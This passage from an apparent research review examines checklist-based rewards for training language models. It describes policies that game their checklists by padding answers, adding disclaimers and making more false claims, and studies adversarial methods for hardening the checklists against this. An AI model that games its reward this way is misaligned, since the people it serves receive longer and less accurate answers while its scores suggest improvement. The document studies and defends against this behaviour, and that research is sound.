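People also leave requirements out of checklists. In *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), experts examined 85 checklists and rubrics from five collections and sorted their defects into eight types. A list has the defect "missing criteria" if the prompt implies a requirement that a grader could check, but no item covers it. The experts found this defect in 47.4% of the human-written lists and 36.7% of the generated ones, which came from three collections, including RLCF's WildChecklists.

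These percentages match 9 of 19 human-written lists and 11 of 30 generated lists. With samples that small, the difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that models write more complete lists than people. Omissions are common in both kinds of list, and they may be more common than the figures suggest, because the definition covers only requirements that the prompt implies and so excludes faults that appear only after training.

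The rates of other defects differed more between the two groups. The experts judged 63.2% of human-written lists misaligned or too rigid, compared with 20.0% of generated ones. Generated lists more often contained unexplained subjective terms (86.7% against 52.6%) or combined several requirements in one item (60.0% against 26.3%).

Sun and colleagues found faults in RubricBench's human lists as well. Their method collects 1,024 general criteria by comparing better and worse responses, and learns a weight for each. For a new prompt, it selects six of these criteria without seeing the responses. As the judge, GPT-OSS-120B picked the better response 82.8% of the time with these criteria, 83.1% with the human lists, and 59.0% with lists it wrote itself.

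Although their totals were similar, the learned criteria and the human list disagreed on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. When a user wanted a short, polite email, the human list favored a longer reply with unrequested topics because it seemed more complete. When a user asked for a personal statement to be polished, the learned criteria favored a neat list of suggestions over the revised text, because none of them checked whether the response had done the task. They also had no criterion for asking for clarification when a prompt was ambiguous. The learned criteria were weakest relative to the human lists on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concerned safety, which Sun and colleagues link to the small number of refusals in their data. As with RLCF's four candidates, the criteria depend on which faults appear in the examples.

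As with the filter in OpenRubrics, high accuracy at picking the better response doesn't mean that a list is complete. When Sun and colleagues used only one criterion per prompt instead of six, accuracy was still 81.5%. The data may partly explain this result, because the learned criteria came from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences that also supplied part of RubricBench. The researchers removed overlapping text, but the criteria may still reflect preferences typical of that collection.

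Recall against a human list measures coverage more directly, but the list may be incomplete. RubricBench's annotators wrote down essential conditions and did not try to be exhaustive. A generated item that matches none of them may be irrelevant, or it may be a valid requirement that the annotators left out or did not agree on. Zhang and colleagues call the share of unmatched items the "hallucination rate", which suggests they are all mistakes.

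The annotators also wrote their lists without seeing any responses, to keep them neutral. If candidate-based generation found faults that are hard to anticipate from the prompt, many of its best items would match nothing in a human list and would count as hallucinations.

Finally, recall weights every item equally. A list that matches four out of five human items has a recall of 80%, whether the missing item concerns a minor preference or a dangerous error. For training, a more useful measure would be the share of the trained policy's serious faults that at least one item would catch. To measure that, people would have to read the trained policy's responses and look for faults without relying on the checklist.

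## What does training do when the checklist leaves out a failure?

The most direct evidence comes from the second half of the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. After measuring how policies exploit a judge's mistakes, they took a policy trained with the stronger judge, which makes far fewer mistakes, and examined whether its answers to medical questions had improved in ways the checklists barely mention.

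### Opposite verdicts

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared the trained policy's answers with those of the same model before training. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklists, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they saw no checklist. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 of the 500 prompts. On 304 of those, the judges favored the trained policy when they used the checklists and the untrained one when they didn't.

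The judges without a checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The damage was smaller in science, where the overall rating fell by 0.31 and the trained policy won 37.6% of its comparisons. Policies trained with the weak judge lost 1.65 points in science and 2.26 in medicine, so a better judge reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

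Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy once, but another group has since found the same reversal. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same starting model, medical data and instructions for the judges that had no checklist, but a different training judge. Its policy, trained on the ordinary checklist score, won only 10.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model.

The effect was weaker when Mahmoud and colleagues tested their policy on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by 0.24. A likely reason is that the policy's answers to these prompts were much shorter, about 3,400 characters instead of 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, but that can't explain the smaller drop in these ratings, because the policy never trained on those criteria and the judges never saw them.

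### What the items reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the policy responded to an imbalance in the checklists. They used a language model to sort 12,956 items into two broad kinds. Presence items require an answer to contain something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Absence items require it to avoid something or to be correct. The table shows each kind's share of the total weight, and how much of that weight the policy earned before and after training.

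| Kind of item | Share of weight (%) | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| List of things to name | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Style | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| **All presence items** | **90.2** | **27.6** | **42.5** |
| Correctness | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Something to avoid | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
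| **All absence items** | **8.6** | **51.6** | **49.6** |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer, whatever the case. Gains on presence items raised the checklist score by about 13.4 points, while losses on absence items lowered it by 0.2. Even if the policy had failed every absence item, it would have lost only 4.4 points. The checklists included some items on correctness and restraint, but gave them too little weight to offset those gains.

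It is easier to list what an answer should contain than what could go wrong with it. For a question about blood volume in pregnancy, a writer can list the few facts a good answer needs, but not every false, misleading or irrelevant thing an answer might say. A general item such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers many of these failures, but the judge must then check every claim in the answer, which is much harder than looking for one fact. Such an item also conflicts with the aim of keeping items narrow. RubricHub's procedure may add to the imbalance, since its writers work from strong responses, which show what to include more clearly than what to leave out.

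### More claims and more false claims

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. It also contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues tested how these changes were related by comparing each prompt's answers at eight points in training. Pooling all the prompts would have hidden the relationship, because answers to difficult questions satisfy fewer checklist items and contain more errors.

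Among answers to the same prompt, those that satisfied more presence items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with presence items (−0.01), so the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. For absence items, the correlations with length and number of claims were close to zero.

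Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. Their method controls for differences between prompts but not for time, so any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, even if neither causes the other. Shan and Shao claim more than the evidence supports when they label the same findings "Mechanism" and write that the model "exploits" presence items by giving longer answers.

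### Is the omission to blame, or the sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar decline but attributes it to the way the item scores are added together, concluding that the medical criteria "are not to blame". Its strongest evidence is that grouping the items without rewording them recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness.

The two explanations are compatible, because a fault left off the checklist spreads when it also raises an answer's score on other items. The fault goes unpenalized because no item covers it, and much of its benefit comes from adding up separate items, since each extra mention earns its own credit.

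The paper's experiments support this division. Before training, the researchers scored their edited medical answers under several rewards. "Padding" means naming something from the checklist without discussing it. No checklist item forbade the needless test. The last column gives appropriateness after training; the untrained model scored 54.1.

| Reward | Padding | Needless test | Appropriateness |
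|---|---|---|---|
| Items scored separately and added | +7.3 | +0.3 | 26.0 |
| Same items, grouped | −0.3 | −1.4 | 34.9 |
| Same items, one overall score | +1.4 | −4.5 | 36.7 |
| Items added, plus an appropriateness item | +3.0 | −4.6 | 34.2 |

Grouping removed the reward for padding but hardly penalized the needless test. A harmless paraphrase moved these rewards by 1.0 to 1.7 points, so a change of −1.4 points means little. The appropriateness item, which requires an answer to stay in scope and suit the user, penalized the needless test and more than halved the reward for padding.

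The judge that gave one overall score also penalized the needless test, although its checklist didn't mention one, so it must have applied some standard of its own. An overall score therefore doesn't isolate the effect of how items are combined, because it also lets the judge consider things the checklist omits. Grouping isolates that effect better, and its result shows that the sum contributes to the decline. About two thirds of the loss remains with grouping, so the checklist itself may also contribute.

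Combining the overall score with the appropriateness item raised appropriateness to 44.1, a gain of 18.1 points over the ordinary sum. The overall score alone gained 10.7 points and the item alone gained 8.2. The combined gain is close to the total of the separate gains, which suggests that the two changes address largely different parts of the problem. But the paper acknowledges that the added item closely resembles the physicians' criteria used in the test, so its benefit may be overstated. The item also mainly penalizes length. The training judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on this item. That figure rose to 81.7% after the researchers added checklist terms to the answers, but only to 57.1% after they deleted the key sentence.

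Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on more complete checklists, so they can't show that the omissions caused the decline. Ryu and colleagues came closer to testing this. They trained one policy with two generic items, necessity and factual correctness, added to every list, and another with more weight on the absence items. They report better results with their own reward, which combines the checklist score with the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The policy trained on this reward won 68.0% of its comparisons with the untrained model. However, the reward changes both what the judge checks and how the results are combined, so either change could explain its success.

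### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would start with thorough checklists and remove the items for one specific failure, such as recommending needless tests. Researchers would then train four policies from the same model, with the same prompts and judge:

| | Items added separately | Items grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the checklist | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
| Failure removed | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |

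Doctors who didn't know which policy wrote each answer would count the needless tests it recommended. If omission is the main cause, policies 3 and 4 should recommend more of them than policies 1 and 2. If the sum is the main cause, policies 1 and 3 should recommend more than policies 2 and 4, even though policy 1's checklist forbids needless tests. If needless tests increase mainly in policy 3, the failure requires both causes. Counting one specific failure would also avoid the circularity of adding a general item to the checklist and then testing the policy on something very similar. Each policy would need several training runs, since results for the grouped rewards varied by several points between runs.

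### Are judges without a checklist a fair standard?

The judges without a checklist still had criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues gave them the five dimensions in the table above and told them to count false claims. They also told the judges to score an answer that lists many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that is fully accurate. This last instruction comes close to describing the trained policy's faults. Padding can also lower an answer's ratings for conciseness and relevance.

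The factual correctness scale is based on the number of false claims rather than the error rate. One or two false claims earn a 5, and three or four earn a 3. An answer with one false claim out of 20 therefore gets a 5, while an answer with three out of 60 gets a 3, even though their error rates are the same. Counting errors is still reasonable in medicine, where each false claim could harm someone, but the lower rating doesn't show that the policy has less factual knowledge.

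Judges also differ in how they weigh extra length. In the science comparisons from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answers, even though at most 1% of them passed its check for redundant material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. It evidently gave the extra content more weight than the repetition, while GPT-5.6-luna did not.

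These problems don't make the medical result an artifact, because the two research groups gave their judges different instructions and every judge still preferred the untrained model. Language model judges also tend to favor longer answers unless told not to. But neither group asked doctors or patients to compare the answers. There is good evidence that training on these checklists made medical answers longer and less focused, but weaker evidence that people would find them worse overall.

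### What this implies for fixed pairs

All of this evidence comes from training with GRPO. RLCF uses DPO on fixed pairs of responses, so padding that emerges during training can't be rewarded and reinforced further. But if longer answers satisfy more checklist items, they will appear more often among the chosen responses, and DPO will favor length too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites earlier work that found over-optimization in DPO.

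A short run isn't necessarily safe either. In that paper's medical experiments with GRPO, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. Those experiments had no penalty for moving away from the original model, whereas DPO includes one. Appropriateness rose when the researchers instead finetuned a model on fixed responses chosen by checklist score. That is the closest evidence on fixed data, but imitating good responses differs from learning to prefer one response over another.

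RLCF's checklists may also be better balanced. In the list about dyspraxia, the items on conciseness and irrelevant information, together with the universal requirement, carry 48% of the weight. None of them covers factual accuracy, so false claims may be a greater risk for RLCF than padding. RLCF may also make responses longer, since most of its gain on AlpacaEval disappeared after the correction for length.

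Developers who use fixed pairs can look for the problem before training. If the chosen responses are consistently longer than the rejected ones, or contain more false claims, the policy will probably learn to do the same.

### How to detect the problem

A developer should first check whether the judge is scoring the existing items correctly. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for an item and deleted the content the item required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. If a judge still gives credit after this kind of deletion, the policy may be gaining from the judge's mistakes, which a more complete checklist won't correct.

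Criteria that the policy never trained on can reveal failures that its own checklists miss. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical policy every 20 steps on HealthBench-Hard, whose criteria come from physicians. The score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same criteria kept rising to 72%. The paper looks at when the two scores diverge rather than how large the gap is, because a consistently stricter judge would produce a constant gap. The stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much per token, so it is affordable for occasional tests but not for scoring every training response.

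The new criteria must also differ in kind from the old ones. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with the strong judge, its HealthBench score rose by almost half, but judges without a checklist preferred the untrained model on 57% of the HealthBench prompts with a clear winner. HealthBench's full set of criteria also consists mostly of presence items (76.1% of the weight), so it rewards much of the same behavior as the old criteria. The physicians' consensus criteria exposed the decline in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* because they assess whether an answer suits the user.

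Comparing answers without a checklist can catch faults that nobody thought to list. It helps to show each pair of answers in both orders, use judges from different companies, and try more than one set of instructions, since the instructions can influence the result. The most useful answers for a person to read are those that win when judged with the checklist but lose when judged without it, because they are the most likely to contain a fault the checklist misses.

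Response length is the easiest thing to monitor, but monitoring it may not reveal a decline. In the small experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch, the validation score fell from 0.795 at step 25 to 0.629 at step 45, although response length did not rise steadily. Longer answers can also have a good cause. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) attributes longer solutions to the policy's attempts to write out a complete argument.

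A developer learns more by counting claims and errors, especially if the count separates different kinds of error. In the same mathematical work, training cut "miracle steps", where a solution jumps to the right answer without valid reasoning, from 175 to 50, but "outcome irrelevance" errors rose from 67 to 118. A developer who tracked only the total would have seen an improvement and missed this increase.

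## How can an incomplete checklist be found and repaired?

The tests in the previous section can reveal a fault in a trained policy, but by then the developer has already paid for the training. Several recent methods look for missing items earlier. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, give an invented example of what such a method has to find. A user supplies a small sales workbook and asks a model to add a Total column to the Q3 sheet and leave the other sheets unchanged. The checklist has three items, and three attempts score as follows:

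| | Formulas | Pasted numbers | Formulas, plus a restyled header on another sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 has a Total column | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each total is the sum of its row | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No other sheet has changed | Yes | Yes | Depends on the judge |
| *Not on the checklist: totals update when the figures change* | Yes | No | Yes |

The first two attempts receive the same score, so training a policy on this checklist doesn't favor formulas. But if the user later corrects a monthly figure, only the formulas will give the right total. The prompt doesn't mention formulas either, so rereading it might not reveal the omission. Comparing the two workbooks side by side makes the difference obvious.

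### Asking a reviewer what is missing

*Rubricon* describes a way to find omissions by examining finished responses. A model writes five draft checklists, and the procedure keeps the draft whose items best separate a strong model's responses from a weak model's. It then looks for missing items in four steps:

1. **Gap fill** takes useful items from the four rejected drafts.
2. **Prompt coverage** splits the prompt into separate requirements and adds an item for any requirement that the list doesn't fully cover.
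3. **Negative probing** has a model write a deliberately poor response that the list might not catch. A reviewer names the defects.
4. **Completeness probing** has a model write a response that is meant to satisfy every item. A reviewer names anything that a good answer would still need.

In the last two steps, another language model reviews the response, and a further model call turns the relevant findings into new checklist items. The reviewer is given the prompt and the response but not the checklist, so the existing items can't influence its review. In the workbook example, a response written to satisfy the three items might contain pasted numbers, and the reviewer might flag that the totals won't update.

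The procedure then removes any item that the weak model passes noticeably more often than the strong one, and any item that a weak or evasive response could satisfy.

*Rubricon* tests the lists on four benchmarks that have expert-written checklists. For each prompt, it ranks responses from eight models once with the generated list and once with the expert list, then measures the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

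| Stage | Correlation with expert rankings | Average number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Average draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Best draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After gap fill | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| After prompt coverage | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| After negative probing | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| After completeness probing | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Checking the list against the prompt again brought no improvement on average, but the two steps that examined new responses raised the correlation by 0.033. This supports the idea behind candidate-based generation, that responses reveal requirements the prompt does not. A second round of adding and pruning raised the correlation to 0.428, which is still only moderate agreement with the experts. The best alternative method reached 0.393.

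In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B was trained with GRPO on 1,204 HealthBench prompts. On 500 other prompts, it scored 4.5% higher after training on Rubricon's lists than on lists from that alternative. The advantage held when two other judges graded the same responses. However, the earlier medical experiments showed that a HealthBench score can rise while answers become longer and less suitable.

Completeness probing could add to that problem. A reviewer asked what is missing will mostly suggest more content, and the medical checklists already gave about 90% of their weight to content that an answer must include. Negative probing seems more likely to produce items about errors. Pruning assumes that the stronger model's habits are better. If the strong model tends to write too much, the weak model may pass an item against needless detail more often than the strong one, and pruning would then delete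 an item the list needs.

### Comparing attempts that differ

Hasanbeig and colleagues look for differences that no item registers. Their method, RubricCraft, takes an existing checklist and several independent attempts at the task. A grader gives each attempt a verdict on every item and must cite its evidence. An analyzer then looks for four kinds of defect:

- Good attempts fail an item, so the item may be unfair.
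- Attempts differ in an important way that no item covers, as with formulas and pasted numbers.
- Every attempt gets the same verdict on an item, so the item may be useless.
- The judge can't settle an item from the evidence, as with the restyled header.

The third pattern is only a warning, because every attempt may happen to pass a necessary safety item. Another model edits the list, and the grader scores the same attempts again. In the example, the editing model would add an item on whether the totals stay live, and would specify whether restyling counts as a change.

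The researchers evaluated RubricCraft on SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark of business workbooks. Three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5, attempted 259 tasks. An output counted as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells it was supposed to change matched the reference solution. RubricCraft's checklists passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs, while checklists that the same model wrote from the task and the source workbook passed 42.6%.

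Most of that improvement did not come from the repairs. Unlike the other writer, RubricCraft's list writer could see how the reference solution differed from the original workbook. The researchers also graded Astra's outputs three times to separate the effects of the stages.

| Checklist | Wrong outputs passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Written from the task and workbook | 47.3 |
| RubricCraft, before repair | 32.7 |
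| RubricCraft, repaired using one model's attempt | 32.1 |
| RubricCraft, repaired using three models' attempts | 40.6 |

Repair based on one attempt changed almost nothing, as expected for a method that depends on comparing attempts. Repair based on three models' attempts had a larger effect, but made results worse by this measure, partly because the measure was unreliable. Reviewer agents audited 19 of the 20 repairs that only the three-model comparison had triggered. They judged 11 to be improvements, 4 harmful and 4 neutral, and found errors in the reference solutions for 11 of the 19 tasks. When a repaired checklist correctly passes an output that conflicts with a faulty reference, it appears to have passed a wrong one. But some of the harmful repairs did make the checklist accept a mistake that all three models had made.

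These results come from the same outputs that guided the repairs, and no policy was trained on the repaired lists. They are reasonable evidence that different attempts expose different defects, but not that the repaired lists would be better rewards. The attempts also have to differ on whatever the checklist is missing. If all three models had pasted their totals, the comparison would have revealed nothing to add. Hasanbeig and colleagues recommend varying the models and settings for this reason, and warn that uniformly strong attempts are almost as uninformative as uniformly weak ones.

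### Setting an adversary on the checklist

Ordinary attempts may not contain the faults that training will later encourage. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, therefore use a language model to attack the checklist before the policy can. Each round of their method, RubricArmor, has four steps:

1. An attacker writes a response that is meant to pass every item but fail the task, and describes the defect.
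2. A judge scores the response on the checklist. If it passes every item, a separate quality judge, which never sees the checklist, decides whether the defect is real and does substantial harm.
3. If so, a repair agent makes the smallest change to the checklist that would catch the defect.
4. The response must now fail at least one item, and a reviewer must confirm that the other valid items are intact.

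The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says the city is in Asia. The original list checks only the city's name, so the repair adds a check on the continent.

Yang and colleagues tested the lists on nine sets of response pairs with known preferences. They also removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered.

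| How the list was improved | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No improvement (written from the prompt) | 70.1 |
| Attacker describes defects but writes no response | 71.7 |
| Model writes a passing response with no deliberate defect | 72.8 |
| Full attack and repair | 77.1 |

Asking a model to criticize its own list helped little, as did examining a response written only to satisfy that list. Combining the two worked much better, presumably because the quality judge can use a written response to check whether the alleged defect exists. The third variant also skipped the quality judge, so it doesn't exactly test Rubricon's completeness probe, which uses a reviewer.

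RubricArmor improved the lists without making them much longer. On one group of prompts, the average rose only from 4.36 items to 4.66, because many repairs made existing items more precise. This is an advantage over methods that mainly add items, since a long list gives a policy more opportunities to earn credit by padding its responses.

In the workbook example, an attacker could pass all three items by pasting the numbers. The repair would then depend on the quality judge, which might rate correct totals as good enough. Requiring substantial harm keeps trivial items off the list, but it also leaves smaller omissions in place.

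### Why errors among the best responses matter most

An attack finds bad responses that score well, but a checklist can also fail by ranking good responses above excellent ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that errors among these high-reward responses harm training most, and focuses on them.

The argument follows from the training objective in the first section. For the policy that maximizes that objective,

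probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(r/β)

Because the reward r is in the exponent, training multiplies the probability of high-scoring responses far more than that of mediocre ones. Low-scoring responses almost disappear, so the scorer's ranking of them hardly matters.

Suppose a policy writes equal numbers of responses whose true quality is 20, 40, 70 and 90 out of 100. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and β set to 0.1, three scorers lead to these results:

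| Scorer | Average quality after training |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 87 |
| Swaps the scores of the 20s and the 40s | 87 |
| Swaps the scores of the 70s and the 90s | 72 |

Both faulty scorers misrank the same proportion of pairs, so they would score equally on an ordinary test of preference accuracy. Only the one that errs at the top harms the policy. This is another reason a scorer's accuracy on RewardBench may be a poor guide to its value in training.

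It also shows which items are worth adding. An item on whether the workbook has a Total column separates failed attempts from competent ones, but all the best attempts will pass, so separating those takes a harder item, such as one on live formulas. *Chasing the Tail* obtains such items by having a language model write a checklist from strong and varied responses. A policy seldom produces excellent responses before training, so these examples come from other sources. A reward model trained on them might learn to favor another model's style, whereas a checklist item about formulas should not depend on style. RubricHub similarly derives its harder items by comparing two high-scoring responses.

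This approach assumes that the model writing the items can identify why one strong response is better than another, which is harder than spotting an obvious fault. The exponential formula also describes training that has reached its maximum, so the effect will be smaller in a short run like RLCF's.

Yang and colleagues trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 WildChat prompts to compare lists from this method with their own. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each HealthBench-Hard figure is an average over five aspects of quality, including accuracy and communication.

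| Lists used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| Written from the prompt | 32.9 | 30.2 | 29.6 |
| Chasing the Tail | 40.0 | 31.9 | 30.0 |
| RubricArmor | 39.6 | 33.6 | 32.2 |

Chasing the Tail gained 7.1 points over ordinary lists on AlpacaEval, but only 1.7 after correction for length. Items that distinguish strong responses may often require additional material, which would explain the longer answers. RubricArmor kept more of its advantage. Across the three policies, its lists gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on general benchmarks, though some margins were small. With Qwen3-4B, the length-corrected scores for the three kinds of list were within 0.7 points of one another.

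Yang and colleagues call these results indirect evidence that their method reduces reward hacking. They did not check whether the defects the attacker invented were the ones that policies develop in training. A direct test would be to train a policy on the original lists, collect its worst high-scoring responses, and count how many the repaired lists reject.

### Changing the list during training

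A developer can wait for the policy's faults to appear instead of predicting them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares the current policy's responses with those of a reference policy during training. A language model, o3-mini, extracts new checklist items from the differences. If the policy has started to paste its totals while the reference policy still writes formulas, this comparison could reveal that the checklist lacks an item requiring formulas.

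The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for three epochs on two datasets, one general and one that requires expert knowledge, with eight pairwise comparisons to find new items. Both versions of the method did better than training on fixed human-written lists or on a judge's overall rating. The evaluation used fixed lists that contained none of the new items, so the policy couldn't score well just because its new training criteria had been added to the evaluation. For the same reason, the evaluation doesn't directly show whether the new items prevented the faults that prompted them.

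*DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving lists for deep research, in which a model searches the web and writes an answer from what it finds. Its instructions require the model to support every non-trivial claim with retrieved evidence and never to invent a citation. A checklist written before training can require citations, but its writer doesn't know which sources the model will find or how it will misuse them. A list that changes during training can cover both.

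Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, revises existing checklist items instead of adding new requirements. The checklist stays fixed during each stage of training. At the end of a stage, MetaRubric gives more weight to the kinds of item that the policy fails most often, within limits that stop a minor item from outweighing an essential one. It also rewrites items whose wording has let the policy earn credit too easily. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", so that a general remark about regional differences no longer passes. MetaRubric keeps a revision only if it brings the judge into closer agreement with a panel of reference judges on held-out responses and a reviewer confirms that the original requirement is unchanged. It could therefore clarify whether restyling a header counts as a change, but it couldn't add an item about live formulas.

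Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-4B on medical conversations and a related model on questions about dental X-rays.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard, accuracy | Dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| GRPO with a fixed checklist | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| MetaRubric's final checklist, used from the start | 9.0 | 21.8 |
| MetaRubric | 13.0 | 26.4 |

MetaRubric also requires evidence before it gives credit for an item, and adds a reward for including facts that another model can recover from the response. But a good part of the gain comes from updating the checklist. Freezing the checklist's wording and weights lowered the scores by 3.2 and 4.4 points, while removing the evidence checks lowered them by 1.2 and 2.6.

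### The cost of a moving target

Surprisingly, a new policy trained from the beginning on MetaRubric's final list recovered only 5% and 21% of MetaRubric's gains (third row of the table), and did worse than ordinary training with a fixed list. Fan and Yoon suggest that the order of the revisions matters, since an emphasis that suits a policy late in training may not suit it at the start. They ran each configuration once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. If the pattern is real, developers who publish only the final list can't expect others to reproduce the result.

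A changing list also makes progress harder to measure. If a policy's score falls from 80 to 70 after the list gains three difficult items, the cause may be worse responses or the stricter list. Distinguishing between them requires a fixed set of criteria that is not used in training, like the one in the online experiments.

Repairs made before training avoid these difficulties, and the developer makes them only once, but they can still take a lot of compute. Hasanbeig and colleagues report an average of 575,000 tokens per task for a run that used a single model's attempts. At that rate, repairing all 130,000 lists in WildChecklists would take about 75 billion tokens, although most chat messages need far less work than a spreadsheet. RubricArmor's compute use levels off after three rounds because more than half of the prompts stop early. Methods that update the list during training need new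 comparisons throughout every run.

Yang and colleagues object that these methods respond only to behavior the policy has already produced, so some training has rewarded the fault before the checklist changes. That is true, but an attack before training can only produce faults the attacker thinks of. Using both could help, with an attack to remove the predictable weaknesses and comparisons during training to catch the rest.

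### Leaving items out at random

Rubric Dropout makes a checklist harder to exploit without adding or rewriting any items. At every training step, it removes a random selection of items from the reward, always leaving at least three. A policy that has found an easy way to satisfy one item therefore isn't rewarded for it every time. Rewards for all responses to the same prompt use the same remaining items, so they are comparable. The judge still scores the full list in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

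They trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical and scientific prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the policy on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, whose criteria were not used in training. The table averages the policy's scores over steps 400 to 600, after the policy without dropout had passed its peak. "False credit" is the share of items that the training judge passed and the stronger judge rejected.

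| Share of items dropped | Medicine, score | Medicine, false credit | Science, score | Science, false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Peak scores changed little in medicine and rose by about two points in science, so the main benefit was a smaller decline later. Dropping 60% of the items in medicine lowered the score to 27.7, below the score from ordinary training, probably because too few items remained to cover the important qualities.

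The science result is more convincing than the medical one. Most configurations were run only once, but the researchers repeated two of the medical runs with a 4-billion-parameter model. Two runs with identical settings averaged 23.1 and 26.2, a difference larger than the improvement from dropout in medicine with an 8-billion-parameter model.

Near-duplicate items weaken the method because one copy may remain when the other is dropped. If two items express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Grouping similar items and dropping each group together improved the average score in both subjects at all three model sizes, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the model with repeated runs, and it shrinks to about 0.9 points when both pairs of runs are included.

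### What dropout can and cannot fix

Yang and colleagues give a short derivation that helps to identify the limits of their method. Let u be a response's lead over its group's average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If each item has an independent probability f of removal, then

E[u] = (1 − f) · u_full

Var[u] = f(1 − f) · Σ w_k² · d_k²

Here u_full is the lead on the complete list, w_k is the weight of item k, and d_k is how far the response's verdict on that item is above or below the group's average. On average, dropout shrinks every lead by the same proportion, and GRPO's later division largely cancels this change. Dropout mainly adds noise, especially when a lead depends on one heavily weighted item.

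Suppose one response leads by 10 points because of a single item, while another leads by 10 because of ten items worth one point each. With half the items dropped, both leads average 5, but the first is either 0 or 10, while the second usually falls between 3 and 7. Training therefore gives a steadier reward to a response that is better in many ways than to one that exploits a single item. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their results.

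If the intuition is right, dropout should work best against tricks that satisfy one item or a few similar ones, such as opening every answer with a summary. It should be less effective against padding that earns a little credit on many different items, because the padding would still raise the score under most random selections of items.

Dropout can't supply a missing item. No subset of the workbook checklist will favor formulas over pasted numbers, because none of its items covers that difference. Dropout may still reduce an unlisted fault if the fault spreads because it helps the policy satisfy a listed item. The improvement on unfamiliar criteria is consistent with this effect, but it could also occur because dropout reduces the reward the policy gains from the judge's mistakes.

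Random removal can also drop an item that guards against a particular fault. If RLCF used dropout, it would sometimes omit its universal requirement, and an overview that avoided the question would receive no direct penalty at that step. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers could exempt essential items from removal, but they did not test this.

### Something must recognize the failure

A checklist item can be added for a failure only after a person or model has recognized that failure. RLCF's universal requirement, ProRubric's failure clauses and the criteria that He and colleagues added to discourage reward hacking all address faults that their writers could already describe. The self-internalization gap can indicate that a policy has stopped learning what its checklist requires, but it can't identify missing requirements.

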